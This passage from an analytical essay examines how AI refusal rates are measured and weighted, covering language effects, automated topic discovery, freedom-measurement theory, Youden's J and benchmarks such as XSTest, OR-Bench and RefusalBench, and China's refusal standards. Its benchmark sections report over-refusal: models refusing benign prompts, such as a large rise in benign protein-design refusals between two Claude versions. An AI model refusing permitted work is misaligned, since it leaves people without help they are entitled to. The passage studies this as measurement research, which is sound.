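Results on the same topic can vary widely with the language and the task the user requests. On the ten topics where Chinese models most often substituted official material, CEIAS found an average substitution rate of 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. Zhipu's GLM-5 went from 8% to 62%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14%. The model with the lowest rate of the four was therefore GLM-5 in English but Qwen 3.5 in Mandarin.

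Lim and Röttger found a similar reversal on Chinese issues. In English, DeepSeek refused less often than the three other models, but in Chinese it refused more often than both American models. In AI Watchman, by contrast, DeepSeek refused Chinese sensitive topics at nearly the same rate in both languages. The two studies used different subjects and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but together they rule out a standard correction for language. Testing every model in English is convenient and treats them all alike, but it measures some of them in a language that many of their users never use.

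Content policies restrict tasks as well as subjects, so the choice of task affects the results. A user might ask for the date in June 1989 when the army opened fire, an opinion on whether the government acted justly, or a leaflet for a memorial march. A company that wants to avoid taking sides may answer the first request and refuse the second. One that bans campaign material may refuse only the third. A state ban on the whole subject could affect all three. A list of factual questions will therefore make politically cautious companies look open, while a list of leaflet requests will make them look more like companies under a state ban.

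The published rates are consistent with this, though the tests differ in too many ways to prove it. Models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of AI Watchman's requests to repeat a page, but 41% of the Oversight Board's requests for a political opinion. The task can also cause refusals that have little to do with the topic. GPT-4.1 sometimes cited copyright when declining to repeat a Wikipedia page, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. It presumably would not have raised copyright if asked a question about the same page.

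### Letting a program find the topics

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search for topics. The program prompts a model to name topics it treats as sensitive, removes duplicates, and tests each remaining topic with six requests. If at least half of these fail, the program records the topic as refused and uses it to find others. An earlier version put every topic into a fixed question such as "What do you think of [topic]?" and missed refusals that depended on the kind of request, such as asking about the model's own preferences.

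The researchers first tried the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. The program found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures), slightly more than the 28 found by asking the model for a list. The advantage was much larger on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where the program found more than ten groups of Chinese political topics and direct questions revealed none.

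The program also found political refusals in a compressed version of a model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had modified to remove DeepSeek's political censorship. Perplexity was using this version in its live service. The company's own fixed test had found no censorship left, but it had run that test on the uncompressed version, where the program found none of these refusals either. Rager and colleagues present this as a case of automated discovery catching what a fixed list missed, but Perplexity's questions may have been adequate and the version it tested the wrong one.

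Discovery works well for finding gaps in a list, but it doesn't produce a ranking by itself. It gives each model its own list of refused topics, and any model will score badly on its own list. A tester could pool the lists and put every topic to every model, but then the result would depend on how finely the program divides subjects. Rager and colleagues' summary has more than ten entries for sensitive Chinese subjects and one for medical advice, so counting refused entries would give the Chinese subjects over ten times the weight of medical advice. The method also needs control over the start of a model's response, which OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't offer when the study appeared.

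A more radical approach uses no questions at the discovery stage. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same text and pick out patterns that occur in only one of them. They found a pattern linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one linked to claims of American superiority in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one linked to refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' behavior accordingly, which is good evidence that the patterns help cause that behavior.

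This method requires a model's weights, so it can't cover most commercial chatbots. It also looks for differences between two models, so a restriction they share may not stand out. And it still depends on a sample, because the program learned from 100 million matched pieces of web text and chat conversations. It may miss restrictions on topics that such text rarely mentions.

### The missing lists for liability and brand

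The copyright pattern in GPT-OSS-20B is unusual because most of the evidence on refusals concerns politics or safety. There seem to be few question sets designed to test restrictions that protect a company from lawsuits or embarrassment. AI Watchman, Yadav and colleagues' prompts and the CEIAS questions all start from social or political subjects.

Refusals that look like liability protection appear in these tests only as a by-product. GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, and the stated reason was that the allegations could be defamatory. Using their program, Rager and colleagues found that the version of DeepSeek-R1 they tested refused some requests involving intellectual property and legal, medical or financial advice. Neither result shows how often models refuse because of liability, since stated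 reasons are unreliable and a refusal to give medical advice could be meant to prevent injury as well as lawsuits.

A tester could build a liability list from court filings and news reports. The filings cover song lyrics that publishers have sued over and people who have sued over defamation by chatbots, such as Mark Walters. News reports also cover people who only threatened to sue, such as Brian Hood. The list would overrepresent countries where people sue often and courts publish their records, but readers could at least see that bias.

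A list for brand protection would be harder to build because there are no comparable records. One option is to ask each model about its own maker's scandals, failed products and competitors, though a refusal to discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI might be for legal reasons and not to protect the brand. Without such lists, a ranking based on political questions can make a company with few political restrictions look open even if its model avoids large areas of law, medicine or the company's own business. Model B would look open in this way on a list of questions only about Chinese politics.

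## Weighting topics by importance

A tester who divides refusals by responses has already chosen weights. If 300 of 1,000 prompts concern politics, politics makes up 30% of the score, even if nobody decided that it deserved 30%. The tester can also set the weights openly. Let R(t) be a model's refusal rate on topic t and w(t) the weight of that topic, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

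weighted score = sum over all topics of w(t) × R(t)

The plain refusal rate weights each topic by its share of the prompts. If the weights are set separately, the number of prompts on a topic affects only how precisely the tester measures R(t). A tester could ask 500 questions about Tiananmen to get a reliable rate and still give the topic a weight of 2%.

Adding weighted refusal rates across topics also determines how much a change in one topic offsets a change in another. If politics has a weight of 0.4 and song lyrics 0.1, a rise of one percentage point in political refusals cancels out a fall of four points in lyrics refusals. Adding these topics is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks that no number of lyrics could make up for a missing account of a massacre.

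### Four ways to set the weights

One option is to weight topics by how often people ask about them. Consumer price indices similarly give food more weight than violins because households spend more on it. People presumably ask chatbots about their health and money far more often than about massacres, so these weights make refusals based on harm avoidance and legal liability look worse. A state mandate that covers a few political events would hardly affect the score.

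Another option is to weight topics by how much people lose without an answer. Someone who can't find out whether two medicines are safe together may lose far more than someone who can't get a limerick. This weighting also makes harm avoidance and liability look worse, because both lead to refusals about medicine and law. It may understate how much political refusals matter, since much of the benefit of political information goes to other people. A voter who learns that the government shot protesters may gain nothing personally, but the country is better off if enough voters know.

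A tester could also give more weight to content that users can't easily find elsewhere. Refusals required by a state would then count more where the government also blocks other sources, and so would refusals that every company makes. Refusals that only one company makes, to protect its brand, would count less.

The last candidate is how strongly human rights law protects the speech. Courts generally protect political speech more strongly than advertising, and governments may restrict some speech for purposes such as public safety if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Weights based on this order make state mandates against political speech look worst. But the law gives only a rough order, without numbers, and it mainly binds governments, not companies. Whether a restriction is necessary also depends on its purpose, so a tester who had decided to ignore motive could end up including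 it in the weights.

| Basis for the weights | Topics that gain weight | Source of restriction that tends to look worse |
|---|---|---|
| How often people ask | Health, money, everyday writing | Harm avoidance and legal liability |
| What people lose without an answer | Medicine, law, personal safety | Harm avoidance and legal liability |
| How hard the content is to find elsewhere | Topics that a government also blocks elsewhere, weapons | State mandates, and harm avoidance where all companies refuse |
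| Rank in human rights law | Criticism of governments, protest, religion | State mandates |

Brand protection is missing from the last column because its effect depends on the topic. A company whose AI refuses to discuss elections to spare the company embarrassment would score poorly under weights based on human rights law, while one whose AI refuses to joke about the company's own products would score fine under almost any weights.

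The first three considerations can be multiplied together:

weight of a topic ∝ (how often people ask) × (loss without an answer) × (share of people who can't find it elsewhere)

Multiplying how often people ask about a topic, the loss from each unanswered question, and the share of people who can't find the answer elsewhere gives the total loss that users can't make up from other sources. Suppose that out of every million questions, 100 are about a common medicine and 2 are about a massacre, and that each unanswered question causes a loss of 5 units. If 10% of people can't find the medical answer elsewhere, medicine gets a weight of 100 × 5 × 0.1 = 50. In a country that blocks most accounts of the massacre, 90% might be unable to find one, which gives 2 × 5 × 0.9 = 9. In a country with an open internet, the share might be 5%, which gives 0.5. The massacre therefore counts 18 times as much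 in the first country as in the second, though the model and its refusals are identical. A tester who wants one worldwide score has to decide whose circumstances to use.

Rank in human rights law doesn't fit into this product. It says which restrictions wrong people most, and the product measures what users lose.

### How the choice of weights changes a ranking

Three invented models refuse requests at these rates:

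| Topic | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Medicine | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Song lyrics | 10% | 30% | 12% |

The next table gives their scores under equal weights and under made-up versions of the four candidates. The weights are in the order politics, medicine, lyrics.

| Basis for the weights | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 26.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
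| How often people ask | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 15.0 | 29.0 | 19.6 |
| What people lose | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 25.7 |
| Hard to find elsewhere | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 45.0 | 23.0 | 52.9 |
| Human rights law | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 47.7 |

A and B tie under equal weights. A refuses 40 points more than B on politics and 20 points less on each of the other topics, so if politics has weight w:

A's score − B's score = 40w − 20(1 − w) = 60w − 20

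A is more restricted than B if politics gets more than a third of the weight, and less restricted if politics gets less than a third. How the tester divides the rest between medicine and lyrics doesn't change this, so people who disagree about which is more restricted disagree about how much politics matters.

C refuses more than A on all three topics, so it scores higher in every row and would do so with any positive weights.

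### Measuring freedom without weights

Philosophers and economists have had much the same argument about freedom, and some think it can be measured without deciding which freedoms matter most. If they are right, and if refusals are similar enough to freedoms, a plain count of refusals might be defensible.

The case against counting comes from Charles Taylor's *What's wrong with negative liberty*, an essay from 1979. Negative liberty is freedom understood as the absence of interference by other people. Taylor compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Britain had freedom of worship but many more traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a city's drivers many times a day, whereas many believers worship in public only once a week. The argument runs roughly as follows:

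1. If freedom were only a matter of how few acts are obstructed, Albania could come out freer than Britain.
2. Albania was not freer than Britain.
3. Therefore, measuring freedom requires a judgment about which acts matter more.

Premise 1 is the weak one. It compares two kinds of restriction, but the Albanian government restricted much more than worship, and a full count might put Britain ahead without any weights. A red light also only delays a driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, some defenders of negative liberty count the combinations of acts that a restriction rules out, as well as the single acts. A ban on worship rules out every way of life that includes worship, while a red light rules out very few.

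Ian Carter defends measurement without value judgments in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), which the introduction to *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Carter, describes as the first book-length treatment of the problems of measuring freedom overall. The central argument can be put this way:

1. Freedom has some value apart from the value of the particular things it allows people to do.
2. A measure that weights each option by its value captures only the value of those particular things.
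3. Therefore, a measure of overall freedom should not weight options by their value.

One reason to accept premise 1 is that people don't know what they will want later, so they have reason to want options they currently see no use for. Carter can agree that the freedom to worship matters more than the freedom to cross a junction quickly. On this view, the freedom to worship is more valuable, but that doesn't mean it adds more freedom. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) similarly treats the quality of a person's options as affecting the value of their freedom and not its amount.

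A measure like this would appeal to anyone ranking AI models, because people with opposed politics could agree on the result. Premise 1 also applies reasonably well to AI models. Users can't foresee everything they will need to ask, so a model that answers almost anything is useful to them, just as a large library is useful even to readers who never visit some of its shelves. Probability also plays a similar role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that how free people are depends partly on how likely others are to stop them, and a refusal rate over repeated runs estimates that likelihood.

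It is hard to find something to count when weighting topics. Carter measures acts by their physical extent in space and time, which gives every act a size that doesn't depend on who describes it, but prompts have no such size. A tester could count the words in the missing answers, but length doesn't reflect importance, since a death toll takes fewer words than a recipe.

This also makes Taylor's objection stronger for chatbots than for countries. A defender of counting can reply that Albania had many other restrictions, because those existed whether or not anyone listed them, but the prompts in a test exist because the tester wrote them. If a test has 1,000 prompts about song lyrics and ten about a massacre, a model that refuses all ten massacre prompts and nothing else has a refusal rate of about 1%, while a model that refuses a tenth of the lyrics prompts has a rate of about 10%. Taylor's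 absurd result then occurs, and there is no complete count to correct it.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Economists have a more formal argument for counting. The usual setup, as Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, presents it in a set of lecture slides, starts with a fixed, finite set of options. The aim is to rank subsets of these options by how much freedom each one offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms leave only one way to do this, which is to count the options in each subset. The axioms, for a ranking that is transitive, are:

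- **No choice:** all sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- **More is better:** a set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

A small example shows why the axioms lead to this result. Suppose one model answers questions only about medicine and politics, and another only about recipes and sport. By the no-choice axiom, {politics} equals {recipes}. Adding medicine to both keeps them equal, so {medicine, politics} equals {medicine, recipes}. Similarly, {medicine} equals {sport}, and adding recipes to both makes {medicine, recipes} equal to {recipes, sport}. By transitivity, {medicine, politics} equals {recipes, sport}. The same steps work for any two sets of equal size, and the second axiom and independence together rank larger sets above smaller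 ones.

The three axioms therefore imply that the model that answers only on medicine and politics would offer exactly as much freedom as the one that answers only on recipes and sport. Rejecting this conclusion means rejecting at least one axiom, and two of them are doubtful when the options are chatbot answers.

The no-choice axiom makes sense for freedom of choice, since a person with one option has no choice, whatever the option is. But people use chatbots mainly to get answers, and someone who can get only medical answers has something very different from someone who can get only sports results.

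The second axiom holds up better. A model that answers one more question is less restricted, even if the question is about nerve gas and the answer is undesirable because a refusal would be safer for everyone else.

The independence axiom fails when questions overlap. Suppose one model answers only "How many people died in Beijing in June 1989?" and another answers only a question about income tax. The no-choice axiom ranks them equally. Now suppose both also answer "What was the death toll of the Tiananmen massacre?" Users of the second model gain a new subject, while users of the first gain almost nothing because they could already get that number. Adding the same question to both models has changed how they compare, which violates the independence axiom.

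The theorem is correct, but it can't justify a plain refusal rate. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle".

Cote compares measuring freedom with measuring inflation. Economists know what inflation is but disagree about how to average price rises when people buy different things, whereas disagreements about measuring freedom are about what freedom is. Refusal scores have both problems. If testers agree to measure what users lose, choosing weights is a lot like choosing the basket of goods for a price index, and surveys could help. But no survey will produce weights that suit everyone if some testers want to measure lost information and others want to measure wrongful interference with speech.

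### What can be ranked without agreed weights

Some comparisons need no agreement on weights. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, combine people's preferences and their freedom of choice in quasi-orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. A similar ranking is available for refusals:

Model X is more restricted than model Y if X's refusal rate is at least as high as Y's on every topic and higher on at least one.

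Under this rule, X ranks above Y exactly when X scores higher under every set of positive weights. If X refuses at least as much as Y on every topic and more on at least one, each term in X's weighted sum is at least as large as Y's and at least one is larger, so X's total is larger. If Y refuses more on any topic, a tester can make Y's score higher by putting nearly all the weight on that topic. In the invented example, the rule ranks C above A but doesn't rank either of them against B.

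Real data can give the same sort of partial result. In Lim and Röttger's test of four models, Qwen3 refused more often than DeepSeek-V3 on all four combinations of subject and language. It also refused more often than Llama 3.3 on all four, but one of those gaps was only about 45 refusals against 36 out of 9,000 prompts, which could easily be chance. For the other four pairs of models, which one refuses more often varies by combination, so their overall order depends on the weights.

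The rule becomes less useful as the list of topics grows. If two models were equally likely to refuse more on each topic, independently of the other topics, the chance that the same model refused more on all k topics would be 1 in 2^(k − 1), which is 25% for three topics and about 0.2% for ten. The chance will be higher for real models if a model that refuses a lot on one topic also tends to refuse a lot on others.

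The result also depends on how the tester divides the topics. C refuses 15% of medical questions and A refuses 10%, but C might refuse 5% of questions about drug doses and 25% of those about mental health, while A refuses 10% of each. Splitting medicine in two would then leave A and C unranked. Adding a topic missing from the test could also leave them unranked, so "more restricted under any weights" covers only weights on the topics tested.

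People who can't agree on numbers may still agree on an order. Suppose everyone accepts that politics matters at least as much as medicine, and medicine at least as much as lyrics. Any weights in that order are a mixture of three simple schemes, so it is enough to check those three:

| Scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics only | 60.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| Politics and medicine, half each | 35.0 | 25.0 | 42.5 |
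| All three equally | 26.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |

In every row, C has the highest score and A scores at least as high as B. The agreed order is therefore enough to rank all three models, with A and B tied only if the weights are equal. This is useful for weights based on human rights law, which provides an order but no numbers. Someone who put lyrics first and politics last would rank B above A.

If people disagree even about which topics matter more, a tester can publish the weight at which two models swap places in the ranking. "A is more restricted than B if politics gets more than a third of the weight" is a complete and accurate result, and readers can apply their own view of how much politics should count.

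### How existing indices set their weights

SpeechMap combines its results into an index that ranks AI companies, with higher scores meaning fewer restrictions. A company's score is a six-month exponential moving average of the scores of all its released models, grouped by month, so recent releases get the most weight. In the first edition, xAI ranked first among 19 companies, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth.

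These weights are based on time, not importance. They suit the index's stated goal, which is to show how far a company has prioritized users' speech in its recent models. They are less suitable for estimating what users experience, because a model's weight doesn't depend on how many people use it. SpeechMap reports that xAI lost first place because of Grok 4.20's low score without reasoning. The model scored 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without it, which averages 80.4% if the two modes count equally. If 95% of xAI's users chose reasoning mode, an average weighted by use would be 96.4%.

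Within each model's score, every question counts the same. The copy of the data in PITTI's *Speechmap collection* contains about 2,400 questions, and AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports nearly 500 themes. An average theme therefore has about five questions and 0.2% of the weight. Medical advice and song lyrics presumably get little or no weight, since SpeechMap tests contentious speech. The project has said that it neglected some topics and might add prompts. Adding 100 themes of the same size would cut the weight of every existing theme by about a sixth, so companies' scores could change even if their models didn't.

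SpeechMap's author says the goal was to follow trends and discourage companies from becoming more restrictive, never for every model to reach 100%. As long as SpeechMap's weights stay fixed, they matter less for that purpose than for the rankings, which compare companies whose refusals may fall on different themes.

Freedom House, an American nonprofit that promotes democracy, uses much more explicit weights in its yearly index of internet freedom. The index rates countries, not AI models, but it also has to combine different restrictions. Its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions worth between 3 and 6 points each. Obstacles to access account for up to 25 points, limits on content for 35 and violations of users' rights for 40. A country with at least 70 points is "free", and one with fewer than 40 is "not free".

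Some of the individual weights are surprising. A country can lose up to 6 points for slow or unreliable internet and another 3 if it is expensive, but at most 6 on the question about punishing people for what they do online, which covers prison sentences. On these questions alone, a country could lose more points for poor, expensive internet than for jailing bloggers, which is close to Taylor's problem with traffic lights. The full index reduces this problem, because a government that jails bloggers will probably also lose points for its laws, its courts and the self-censorship that follows. Freedom House develops the questions with international experts, but it gives no formula explaining why one is worth 6 points and another 3.

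In the index, Freedom House also judges some restrictions more harshly than others. It accepts that a state may restrict some rights if the state respects necessity, proportionality and the rule of law. In its question on blocking, it distinguishes journalism and political expression from sites about gambling, pornography, illegal drugs or copyright violations. Blocking sites in the second group counts against a country if better remedies were available or if the block also affects protected material. A separate question, worth 4 points, covers whether restrictions are transparent and proportionate and whether people can appeal. A ranking of AI models could borrow this approach. Refusing to give a drug dose might lower a model's score only slightly unless its filter also stopped discussion of drug policy, and a company that explained its refusals and let users challenge them would get a better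 score.

Fixed weights can also hide a new kind of restriction. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2024) did not mention legal orders that require generative AI systems to restrict content. The current checklist includes them in the 4-point question on transparency and proportionality, but every question is worth the same as before. A law that forced every chatbot in a country to avoid politics would therefore share those 4 points with several older concerns, although it might also affect the scores on other questions.

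The choice of weights hardly matters for the most extreme countries. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) places Iran, China and Myanmar among the worst environments and Estonia as the freest. Iran's score fell from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026), a Persian-language news report. A country with 9 points has lost nearly all the available points on most questions, so no reasonable set of weights would raise its score much. In the middle of the scale, a small change can matter a great deal, because a single point separates "partly free" from "free". Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries rated free. That figure could shift noticeably if new weights moved one populous country into or out of the "free" category.

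The United States is still in the free group, though its score has dropped substantially over the years. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues in *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020) that the method unfairly penalizes countries like the United States and that the index should focus on true violations such as political persecution. This would mean giving some questions more weight and others little or none. Because Freedom House publishes its questions and their points, critics can say which ones they would change and calculate the effect.

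## Which refusals are correct, and who decides

Weighting topics still treats every refusal as a restriction, so refusing to explain how to make nerve gas worsens a model's score, and refusing nothing earns the best possible score. Many researchers would rather score how accurately a model refuses than how much, giving it credit for refusing what it should and answering the rest.

Judging whether a refusal is correct requires a reference standard, a list of the requests a model should refuse and those it should answer. Refusing a request that should be answered under the standard is an over-refusal. Dai and colleagues point out that refusals embed moral and ethical judgments. Any reference standard also embeds such judgments.

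### Youden's J

One measure of accuracy is Youden's J, which comes from medicine, where it shows how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. For refusals:

J = (refusal rate on requests the model should refuse) − (refusal rate on requests it should answer)

Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. One model refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so its score is J = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Another refuses 50 of each, so J = 0. Both models have a refusal rate of 50%, but only the first refuses dangerous requests more often than harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing also scores 0. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

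J depends on which requests are on each list, but not on how many of each kind the tester sends. With 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones, the first model's refusal rate would fall to 18%, but its J would still be 0.80. J also weights the two kinds of error equally, since answering one more percent of the dangerous requests lowers it as much as refusing one more percent of the harmless ones.

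### The first over-refusal tests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score on these, so they added 200 unsafe questions with similar wording. They read and labeled the responses themselves. The table gives their rates of full refusal, with J calculated from them:

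| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% | 0.615 |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 97.5% | 0.835 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 0.227 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 0.779 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.911 |

Mistral 7B without the safety prompt looks best on the safe questions alone, but it has the lowest J because it also answered most of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 refused safe questions, such as how to kill someone in a video game, apparently because it reacted to alarming words and ignored their context.

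The researchers' own judgment determines which refusals count as correct here. They deliberately chose clear cases, so few people would dispute most of their judgments. But GPT-4 refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might accept such refusals to protect real people's privacy. They also say that lacking safety and exaggerating it are not equivalent problems, and that some over-refusal may be reasonable if it makes a model much safer. J can't reflect that view unless the tester changes the formula.

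The original *OR-Bench* paper (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues at UCLA and UC Berkeley, replaced handwritten questions with machine-generated ones. One language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them to be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The 80,000 prompts that a majority judged safe became the list of requests that models should answer. The researchers also made a harder list of about 1,000 prompts, each of which had been refused by at least three of the largest or newest models.

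Among 32 models tested on the hard list of safe prompts and on 600 toxic prompts, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both lists put the models in the same order. Claude models refused the most on both lists.

The choice of voters affects that result. The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter, but dropped it because it was "overly conservative" and agreed less with the other three. If it had voted, some of the prompts that Claude models refused might have been left out of the benchmark. The benchmark therefore partly measures how far a model departs from the judgments of three competitors, though this doesn't mean Claude was right to refuse those prompts.

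The panel also makes mistakes. In a check against expert labels, it approved 16% of the toxic prompts. The researchers estimate that at most about 1.8% of the approved prompts are toxic, or up to about 1,440 of the 80,000. Good models are most likely to refuse these prompts, so toxic prompts may be much more common on the hard list, where a model would lose points for refusing them.

### RefusalBench

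The most detailed attempt to score refusals by accuracy is RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran on 19 models in May 2026. They wrote three versions of each of 47 tasks in computational protein design, for 141 prompts in total. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the "dual-use" version a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. They describe the task as otherwise constant, although the wording varies a little in the printed example. They gave each model every prompt five times.

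The researchers added 15 control prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. They expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these. Eight models did, including all four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts. Outsiders can check the 141 main prompts, but they have to trust the researchers about the control prompts, which are secret for safety reasons.

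On the main prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, counting both open and indirect refusals. The paper uses this definition in one place, but in another it defines a refusal as an open refusal or a response without usable content. A passage in the results gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9%, which probably includes the responses without usable content. The difference is trivial compared with a spread of more than 94 percentage points.

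A model's country of origin had no detectable effect on how often it refused. On the benign prompts, the median refusal rate was 4.3% for American models and 1.5% for Asian ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The test included only six Asian models and one European, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none, though both are Chinese. The lack of a detectable effect doesn't conflict with Pan and Xu's results, because Chinese law gives companies specific reasons to avoid political topics, and those reasons don't apply to protein design.

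The company behind the model mattered much more. After adjustment for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 78. Anthropic's models refused 44% of the benign prompts, 93% of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones, while the other companies' models averaged 13%, 17% and 25%. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, and a content filter produced all of its refusals of the control prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's service as a whole and not necessarily to what its models learned in training.

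### Which biology prompts deserve a refusal

For their main J score, the researchers treated the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse and the benign prompts as the ones to answer, then subtracted the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J of 0.038, because it refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% in Opus 4.5 to 77% in Opus 4.7, so J fell from 0.671 to 0.234.

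These results show that a high refusal rate can hide poor judgment. It is less clear that Grok 4.20 has the best judgment, because that depends on whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts. The paper describes the benchmark as a test of legitimate research prompts, and the dual-use ones as retaining a legitimate research context. If so, refusing them is over-refusal, but it raises the main J score. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell justified refusals of these prompts from excessive ones without independent experts.

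They also report a second J score, which replaces the dual-use prompts with the 15 control prompts. A third version follows from taking the description of the prompts as legitimate research literally, so that models should refuse the control prompts and answer all 141 others. The last column below subtracts each model's overall refusal rate from its refusal rate on the control prompts:

| Model | Overall refusal rate | J: refuse dual-use, answer benign | J: refuse controls, answer benign | J: refuse controls, answer all 141 |
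|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 | 0.537 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 | −0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.882 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.064 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks poor in the first J column and excellent in the other two. In the last column it leads all 19 models, and Grok 4.20 drops to fifth. Kimi K2.6 scores below 0.1 in every column, so its poor result doesn't depend on this dispute.

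Even people who agree about the dual-use prompts could disagree about which model did best. Grok 4.20 answered 18.3% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none, but Sonnet refused 29.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts. Sonnet comes out ahead if answering a dual-use prompt is more than 1.6 times (29.3 / 18.3) as bad as refusing a benign one. Someone worried about biological weapons could reasonably hold that view. The main J score also excludes the borderline prompts, where Anthropic's models differed most from the rest.

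All of the researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and the paper stresses that a refusal can halt an automated research pipeline. If the company relies on such pipelines, it has an interest in portraying refusals as errors. That may have influenced how the paper presents its findings, for example by calling the change in Opus 4.7 a regression and not a safety improvement. But the main J score, which gives credit for refusing dual-use prompts, favors Anthropic's models more than the stricter version in the last column does.

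### China's lists of questions to refuse

The Chinese state has its own reference standard, with a test that resembles the academic ones. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, requires companies to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Companies test the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. It must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

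*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard that succeeded this document, keeps both thresholds. A model that passes therefore has a J of at least 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05) by China's standard, higher than any model's main J score on RefusalBench. China's refusal test is separate from the 2,000-question test of generated content that CEIAS describes.

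The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover 17 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist core values, which include terrorism and ethnic hatred as well as the political content that the Interim Measures ban. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. Biological weapons don't have their own category, although TC260 mentions them elsewhere as a risk companies should watch. A model could therefore pass this test without receiving anything like RefusalBench's control prompts.

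The bank of questions that a model is supposed to answer has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question, which may help explain why some Chinese models have moved from refusing such questions to answering them with doctrine.

Companies have considerable influence over this standard. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 version, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Under the 2024 document, a company writes its own questions and may run the assessment itself, as long as senior managers sign the report. The two thresholds, 95% and 5%, were requirements in 2024 but moved in 2025 to an appendix marked "for reference". The 2025 text still requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. CEIAS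 says the standards are not merely advisory, but outsiders can't easily tell how strictly regulators apply the thresholds.

### One model under two standards

Consider two invented models, D and E, and 1,000 requests:

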